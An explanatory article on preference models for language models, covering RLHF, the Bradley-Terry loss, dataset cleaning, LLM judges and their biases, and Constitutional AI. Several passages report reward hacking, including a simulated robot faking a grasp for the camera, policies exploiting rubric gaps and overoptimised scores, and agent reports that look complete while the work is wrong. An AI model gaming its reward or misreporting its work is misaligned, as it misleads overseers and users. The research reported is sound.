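# Preference models as stand-ins for human feedback in evaluating and aligning language models

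## What a preference model is and why it stands in for people

A preference model is a machine-learning model that gives higher scores to answers it predicts people would prefer. Most of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers of language models, the systems that underlie chatbots, train a preference model on human comparisons, each recording one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. The preference model can then score answers that nobody has read. Developers use those scores to compare language models and to train them.

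There are too many of these judgements for people to make them all. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model on 2 million of its own answers, each of which needed a score, but they collected at most 60,000 human judgements for any one task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of short video clips. At that pace, 2 million judgements would take roughly 1,700 to 2,800 hours, and reading a page of text takes longer than watching a two-second clip. Human judgement is also expensive. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the price of a smaller contract for human comparisons, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000.

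Nobody has a formula for a good answer, though one would take almost no effort to apply. Researchers on summarisation long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a machine's summary overlaps with that of a human-written one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested ROUGE against human comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). On pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, ROUGE picked the one people preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs from the team's better models, it did no better than chance, while the team's preference models were right 62% of the time.

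People recognise a good answer more easily than they can define or write one. They are also more consistent when comparing options than when grading them, as Christiano and colleagues found with video clips and Ziegler and colleagues saw in early trials with text. A preference model learns from a limited number of human comparisons to produce a score, which developers use as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for human judgement.

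### One number for each answer

A preference model takes a prompt and one complete answer as input and outputs a single number, called a score. Developers usually build one by replacing the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs the score. A low score may reflect a factual error or a rude tone, and the output doesn't show which.

The link between the number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then:

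P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores, which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being the preferred answer. That chance rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1 and 88% if A is ahead by 2, and falls to 27% if A is behind by 1. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so a third point of lead adds only about seven percentage points.

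Only the differences between a preference model's scores are meaningful. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the textbook, shows that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means something only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Developers pick a zero point for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. A gap of 1 between two preference model scores corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

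The formula gives probabilities because people disagree. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

The formula still makes strong assumptions. Score gaps add up, so a model that gives A a 73% chance of being preferred to B, and B a 73% chance of being preferred to C, must give A an 88% chance of being preferred to C, whatever people would actually choose. If most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could represent those preferences. The formula also makes the chance of someone choosing the lower-scored response approach zero as the gap widens, but careless people make mistakes at any gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every prediction at 95%.

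### The three steps of RLHF

The best-known use of preference models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to raise the score its answers get from a preference model fitted to human comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and the policy is whatever chooses the actions. A language model is a policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

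Researchers measure the size of that move with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer drawn from the trained policy, they take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of these values over many answers, measured in nats, and is zero when the two policies are identical. If training only discarded answers and left the rest in their old proportions, a policy at 6 nats would have kept about one part in 400 of its original distribution, and a policy at 10 nats about one part in 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues held their policies near these two distances in two of their experiments.

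*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, divides RLHF into three steps. In the first, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Before this step, the model has only learned to continue text, mostly from the internet. Afterwards, it follows instructions passably and can serve as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

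Developers next train the preference model. They sample several answers to each prompt, mostly from the starting policy, and ask people which they prefer. They then adjust the preference model's parameters to maximize the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choices.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which needs no human reader. The policy generates answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those in the preference model's training data. Developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and repeat the last two steps.

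### From simulated robots to text

The line of work that led to RLHF for language models began with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of policies acting in these settings. They fitted the preference model while the policy was still learning and kept adding comparisons as its behaviour changed, but people judged less than 1% of what the policies did. On eight robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons each, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, it equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and fell well short on others.

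OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. People spent less than an hour making these comparisons, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant flip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The failure came from mistaken human judgements, which the team corrected by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

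In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined human comparisons with expert demonstrations, a method that outperformed pure imitation on seven of nine Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues then moved to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it to continue stories in a vividly descriptive style with only 5,000 human judgements, each a choice among four continuations. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

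The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 judgements, the policy mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The preference model had captured what the labellers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted.

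Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and regularly checking their work. Their released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training data. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage over imitation.

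### Evaluating and training are different jobs

To evaluate a language model with a preference model, developers collect the language model's answers to a set of prompts, score each one with the preference model and average the scores. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of their imitation-trained model in this way. They also used the scores to decide which of two co-authors had found the better introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts, after each had spent an hour looking. Such evaluations require the preference model to be right on average over ordinary answers. Random errors largely cancel out, so consistent errors are more dangerous. For example, a preference model that consistently overrates long answers gives an unfair advantage to whichever language model writes at greater length.

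Errors in a preference model matter more in training than in evaluation, because training changes which answers appear. Suppose that all answers to a prompt are equally good, and that the preference model scores them all 0 except for one in a thousand, to which it wrongly gives a 5. In an evaluation, this raises the average score by 0.005. For training with a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.5, the overrated answers grow from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 96%. Doubling β still leaves them at 13%.

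So the preference model has to be right about the answers that optimisation produces, which may look quite unlike the ones that people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training on the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains the general problem. A preference model that cannot reproduce human judgement exactly learns the best approximation for the starting policy's answers. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would fit better, and no number of further comparisons on the old answers will help. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, heavy optimisation eventually led to scores that ran opposite to people's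 preferences, an extreme case of overoptimisation.

Many errors never cause such trouble, since a real training run may stop far from the theoretical optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training over a limited period. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer starts out more probable than the best one, scoring the mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. The standard test of a preference model, the share of human comparisons it predicts correctly, counts all errors equally. Shang and colleagues devised versions of the test that weight errors by their likely harm in training. These usually tracked the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

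*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, reports similar findings. Preference models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, so it was mainly useful for ruling out poor preference models. It mattered more whether the preference model and the policy derived from the same starting model. When they didn't, even preference models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the policy.

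## Training a preference model on human comparisons

The method that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT in 2022 is still the usual starting point for training a preference model. Researchers have since tried many changes to the model's design and to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but the largest measured gains have come from better data.

### From rankings to pairs

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and collected 33,207 training prompts. Customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website wrote about four-fifths of the prompts, and the contractors wrote the rest. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from each customer. It also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the preference model might have done well in testing only because it had seen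 similar requests from the same person.

For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, noted faults such as made-up facts or violent content, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. The team trained the preference model only on the rankings, leaving out ties. When labelling this training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The team reversed that order for the final evaluation of the policies, so the preference model had learned a somewhat different standard from the one its policies had to meet.

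Having a person rank several answers produces many comparisons from one reading. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. InstructGPT's prompts therefore yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties.

Some ways of asking people for their preferences yield less information than others. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets that illustrate this. In one, people rate every answer from 1 to 100, which ranks the answers and shows how strong each preference is. In the other, people only pick the best of four answers. This gives three comparison pairs instead of the six that a full ranking would give, because it doesn't show how the three losing answers compare with one another.

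### The loss, worked by hand

Once a language model has its new, single-number output layer, training adjusts the whole model to reduce the following loss, which Ouyang and colleagues compute for each prompt:

loss = −(1/C) × Σ ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here C is the number of pairs for the prompt, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the sum runs over the pairs. The loss for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

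Suppose that a labeller ranked three answers, and that the preference model gives them scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, in the labeller's order.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| First over third | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| Second over third | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |

The mean, 0.33, is the loss for this prompt. A model that gave all three answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the model swapped the scores of the second and third answers, giving them −0.3 and 0.4, the loss for that pair would rise to 1.10 and the mean to 0.56.

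The scores in this example are already in the right order, but training would continue to spread them out. Each pair pushes its two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 31%, 18% and 33% for the three pairs. This push weakens as the gap between the scores widens. The first answer's score rises and the third's falls. The second answer's score hardly moves, because the downward push from losing to the first answer nearly cancels the upward push from beating the third.

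### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues found that simply shuffling all the pairs together caused the preference model to overfit within a single pass through the data. It learned the particular answers in the training data at the expense of predicting choices between new ones. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so shuffling can spread one answer over eight separate updates, which makes a single pass rather like eight.

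The team solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so they all contributed to the same update. The model no longer overfitted, and its predictions on held-out comparisons became much more accurate. The change also saved computation, because the model had to process each of nine answers only once, whereas handling the 36 pairs separately would have taken at least 36 passes. Each update used 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs among them. The team went through the data only once because repeating it quickly led to overfitting. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference.

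### A small model to train a large one

A single preference model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three InstructGPT policies, which had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team had also tried preference models with 175 billion parameters, which could predict held-out comparisons better but were less stable to train.

That instability mattered because the reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, called a value function, to estimate the score that an answer will eventually receive. The team started its value function from a copy of the preference model, so an unstable preference model made a poor starting point. Using 175 billion parameters for both the preference model and the value function would also have required far more compute. In preliminary experiments, preference models with 6 billion parameters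 produced equally strong policies. Using the same preference model for every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

The choice of which language model to build the preference model from seems to have mattered little. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a preference model built from the imitation-trained language model. According to an appendix, the team built the final one, "mostly for historical reasons", from a version of GPT-3 it had trained on public datasets of language tasks. The team got similar results starting from either of these models or from plain GPT-3.

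Before reinforcement learning, the team shifted all the scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human-written summaries. A policy that averages above zero on the same prompts therefore scores higher than the labellers' answers on average. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, because adding a constant to every score multiplies e^(r/β) by the same factor for every answer, and that factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

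### Pretraining on public preferences

Good human comparisons are scarce, but the internet has plenty of looser evidence of what people prefer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage called preference model pretraining, which trains the preference model on this evidence before training it on purpose-made comparisons. The Anthropic team took millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The datasets for the last stage of training typically held only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

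The extra stage helped most when those final datasets were small. With 500 pairs, it made models with more than about a billion parameters significantly more accurate but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. The extra stage also improved accuracy on tasks with little resemblance to the websites, such as comparing summaries or judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

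Askell and colleagues got better results by discarding the rankings in the web data. They turned each ranked pair into two new pairs, which trained the model to score the better text higher when it was labelled "good" than when it was labelled "bad", and the worse text higher when it was labelled "bad" than when it was labelled "good". Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about five percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and two points with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained on rankings learns a rigid ordering that it must then unlearn, and an experiment with artificial data supported this.

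In another experiment, the researchers replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. Pretraining on these pairs helped more than pretraining on the original pairs with two later tasks, both of which included machine-written text. The model may therefore have partly learned to tell human writing from machine writing rather than good writing from bad.

The same team tested preference models against models trained only to imitate good examples, to find out when human comparisons are worth using. The preference models were much better at picking out good answers on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarisation, but the two did about equally well on pass-or-fail tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. The code result may be partly due to the strength of the imitation models, which had already learned from a lot of Python.

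### Using the strength of a preference

The standard loss treats a slightly better answer and a far better one alike. Meta's labellers for its Llama 2 models recorded the difference, choosing among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) puts this information into the loss by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss for one pair = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

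The team tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first pair in the worked example has a gap of 0.8. If the labeller called the preferred answer significantly better, the loss rises from 0.37 without a margin to 0.80 with the small margin and 2.31 with the large one, so training widens the gap much more strongly. Adding a margin made the preference model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger margin helped more.

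Meta later dropped the margin because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, it brought diminishing improvements as the amount of data grew. To get more information from each comparison, the Llama 3 team had annotators improve the preferred answer for some prompts. The edited version ranked above the original, which ranked above the rejected answer. As with Llama 2, the team also filtered out pairs whose answers were too similar.

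Other developers have kept some measure of how strong each preference is. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter preference model described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), weights each pair by how much better GPT-4o judged the preferred answer to be. The MultiPref dataset records whether each human preference was clear or slight and how long the annotator took. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this dataset to learn the strength of preferences.

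Modified losses have not consistently outperformed the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several alternatives with it. Some brought marginal gains on difficult conversations, safety or reasoning but did worse on ordinary chat, and the plain loss gave the best balance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared preference models derived from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Every model trained with a modified loss scored lower on average across seven benchmarks than the best model trained with the plain loss. They caution that the result may not hold for other model families.

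### Separating the qualities of an answer

Scoring several qualities separately can show why people rated an answer well or poorly, which a single score can't. In Nvidia's first HelpSteer datasets, people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A preference model trained on these ratings can predict a score for each quality, and developers can decide how much each score should count. For example, they might give no credit for length.

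Comparisons are still used alongside separate ratings, even in the HelpSteer datasets. Nvidia added preferences to the ratings in the second dataset, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the third, from May 2025, among datasets that determine preferences by majority vote. MultiPref combines the two approaches by asking people which answer is better overall and which is more helpful, truthful and harmless.

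Scores for separate attributes have to be combined into one number before they can be used to train a policy. URM, a preference model that *AdaJudge* (2026) uses for comparison, learns how to combine them. It extends one of the 2024 Skywork models with an output layer that scores each attribute separately. This layer brought no overall gain in tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, where URM averaged 69.9 across the seven benchmarks and the model it extends averaged 70.1.

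In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) give their preference models some of the attributes directly, alongside the text: the answer's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of whether the answer is a refusal, and a measure of its similarity to the prompt. All ten language models predicted human choices better with these additions. The method makes it easier to see what the scores depend on, but it also gives the model a direct way to reward length.

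People may weigh the same qualities differently depending on the prompt. For example, safety matters more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats these weights as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the model has to infer. One part of the preference model takes only the prompt and produces a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. Another part takes the prompt and the answer and produces a distribution over features of the text, such as its coherence. The model draws a sample from each distribution and computes the score from the two samples.

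Training rewards the model for predicting the preferred answer, as usual, and penalises both distributions for differing greatly from simple default ones. An optional further term pulls the weights towards the qualities on which the preferred answer scored highest. Removing this term did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues see its main benefit as interpretability, because it ties each weight to a named quality.

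On the first version of RewardBench, VRM was more accurate than an ordinary preference model in all four categories. The largest gain was in safety, where it scored 85% against 77%. The paper's title refers to "authentic human preferences", but the training labels came from GPT-4. The experiments therefore show that latent weights help a model learn GPT-4's judgements, but not whether the weights resemble the ones people use.

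### Cleaning 40 million pairs

By 2025, developers could download tens of millions of ready-made pairs, so quality had become a bigger problem than quantity. *Skywork-Reward* had reported in 2024 that its best preference models came from small, carefully selected datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate preference model on each public dataset. The best one averaged 69.4 across the seven benchmarks, while a model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9.

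They then assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. They cleaned the pairs in two stages, and people took part only in the first.

Language models first drafted notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want and how to choose between the answers. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, then used these notes to check a portion of the pairs. They could consult search engines and language models, and had to check facts with a search engine, but they made the final decision themselves.

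These human-verified pairs guided the labelling of many others over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a preference model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified ones. For every human-verified pair that the preference model got wrong, the team fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a pair that it got right with 90% confidence, the team fetched only one. This concentrated the labelling on the kinds of comparison that the preference model was worst at. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and the team combined their labels. The first stage produced about a million pairs.

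In the second stage, software alone processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team trained another preference model only on the human-verified pairs. A pair could stay if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best preference model from the first stage or the language models' verdict. After both stages, 26 million pairs remained.

People did a small share of the work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. At their estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, that comes to less than $100,000, though the authors who helped were not paid.

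To measure the effect of cleaning, the team trained preference models on an earlier version of the data after each of the eight rounds. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

| Treatment of the data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Cleaning by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Cleaning by people and models | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and put back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

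Training on a further 12 million uncleaned pairs still didn't produce a better model than training on the small starting set. With cleaning, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter preference model to outperform the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. The last row of the table suggests that many of the rejected pairs had the wrong answer marked as better. But the team didn't check the reversed pairs thoroughly and warns that some may be noisy.

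A separate experiment on the first round showed that human annotators were essential, but that most of their value depended on the help they had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points. With notes from language models they raised it by 1.1 points, and with the full procedure, including search engines and other tools, by 3.2 points. Cleaning by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points.

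These gains may be smaller where preferences are a matter of taste. The annotators gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. About three-quarters of the pairs in the collection have an objective answer. Many benchmark questions also have a clear right answer, so this cleaning suits the benchmarks particularly well.

Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data. The team removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. The earlier Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs had this problem. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the dataset's second version left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

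The Skywork models and data were still in wide use in late 2026. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compared published preference models on RM-Bench, which tests whether they can ignore an answer's style, and the 2025 Skywork models scored highest. The study's own experiments used the older 80,000-pair Skywork dataset. In November, *RightDiff* (2026) used the same dataset and three other public ones. One of those three consists of pairs of computer programs that are identical except for a bug that the dataset's makers inserted in one of them. They also deleted comments that pointed out the bug, so that a preference model would have to detect it from the code.

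*RightDiff* trains a preference model to write out its reasoning, using examples from a much larger language model. The team discards any example whose verdict contradicts the label in the dataset. This keeps bad reasoning out of the training data, but it also removes correct assessments of mislabelled pairs. The Skywork team would have tried to reverse those labels instead.

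## Language models as judges and sources of preference labels

Skywork and *RightDiff* both used language models to judge answers. A general language model can do this without special training if the prompt explains what makes an answer good. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. Developers can change an LLM judge's criteria in minutes by rewriting the prompt, whereas an ordinary preference model has to infer what people value from thousands of their choices.

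People still indirectly influence language models' verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that strong language models agree with human preferences because their developers have often trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Four ways to ask for a judgement

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Comparing every pair of models gets expensive because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Each question takes 15 comparisons for 6 models and 435 for 30, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

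Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. The judge receives a prompt and one answer and outputs a grade, often from 1 to 10, so 30 models need 30 gradings per question. But grades can miss subtle differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expect grades to shift more than comparisons do when developers switch to a new judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, got finer grades by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If it gave 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the grade was 7.4.

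A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. The judge receives the criteria with the prompt and answers, and assesses the answers on each criterion. Software or the judge then combines these assessments into a score. Checking each criterion in a separate call multiplies the computation by the number of criteria, while checking them all in one call mainly lengthens the judge's output. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the criteria may come from people, another model or the judge.

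Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, but policies can exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. For example, if a rubric for medical questions gives credit for clear instructions and a reminder to see a doctor but doesn't mention dosage, an answer with a dangerous dose could get full marks.

The fourth form is a generative reward model, trained to write an assessment before giving its verdict or score. It takes the same input as the other forms and may write its own rubric. It may write thousands of tokens for each judgement, whereas an ordinary preference model reads an answer once and writes nothing.

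In all four forms, the judge usually has only the text it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a problem when judging an AI agent's work, because the agent's report may look complete even though the files it was supposed to change are wrong. Some newer judges can run code, inspect files or search the web before deciding, but these abilities have brought uneven gains on benchmarks of human preference.

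### MT-Bench and the biases of early judges

Zheng and colleagues were the first to systematically compare LLM judges with people. They wrote 80 questions for their benchmark, MT-Bench, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, which often depends on the first answer. Six language models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The team also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

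On the first-turn answers in MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, while human voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, which together made up more than a third of the votes. If they all count as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for random verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched, which is when developers most need help.

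To test for position bias, the team generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showed them to each judge in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |

This was a hard test, because people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart either. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency to 77.5%, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive.

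The team tested for verbosity bias by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original, which added length but no information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the judges really preferred their own answers. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

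GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve. In 20 trials, it marked an incorrect answer as correct 14 times. This fell to 6 when the team prompted it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and added that solution to the prompt. Seeing a wrong answer had evidently influenced its working.

Judges have improved since then, but their agreement with people has not risen far. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's third dataset of human preferences. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted the preferred answer between 76% and 80% of the time. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored 73%. On another set of human preferences, no model they tested reached 70%. Disagreement between people limits how high these scores can go, so the scores are of little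 use for ranking the best judges.

### From principles to training labels

An LLM judge's choices between pairs of answers can replace human comparisons in the training data for a preference model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this for harmlessness. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, using only about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

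The team started with a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it. This went on for several rounds, each with a randomly chosen principle. The team then trained a language model to imitate the final versions and used it as the starting policy.

Next, the starting policy produced two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model then chose which answer better fitted a principle, in a multiple-choice format. The team trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

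Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harm, partly because Anthropic had changed what it asked for. In the earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to be evasive. In the new evaluation, Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The result shows how easily developers can change a written objective, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model.

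Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and model labels more directly. They trained one preference model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general language model, then used each to train a smaller policy. To label a pair of answers, they took the probability that PaLM 2 gave to choosing each one, repeated this with the answers in reverse order, and averaged the results. If an answer got 70% when it came first and 50% when it came second, its label was 60%. The second preference model learned from these averages rather than just the preferred answer.

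Human raters then judged the policies. The baseline had no reinforcement learning.

| Human raters' verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The two policies also performed about equally in direct comparisons, with the one trained on AI labels winning 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

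The judge's individual choices matched human ones less closely than these results might suggest. With the best prompts, agreement was 78% on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the first figure with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the same summary dataset. This comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on summaries where the human labeller had been confident. Agreement also depended heavily on model size, and the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of the summary pairs.

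Lee and colleagues also had the judge grade answers directly during reinforcement learning, without training a preference model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a preference model that had learned from the same small judge's labels. One likely reason is that a preference model trained on the starting policy's answers becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Direct grading requires a call to the judge for every answer in training.

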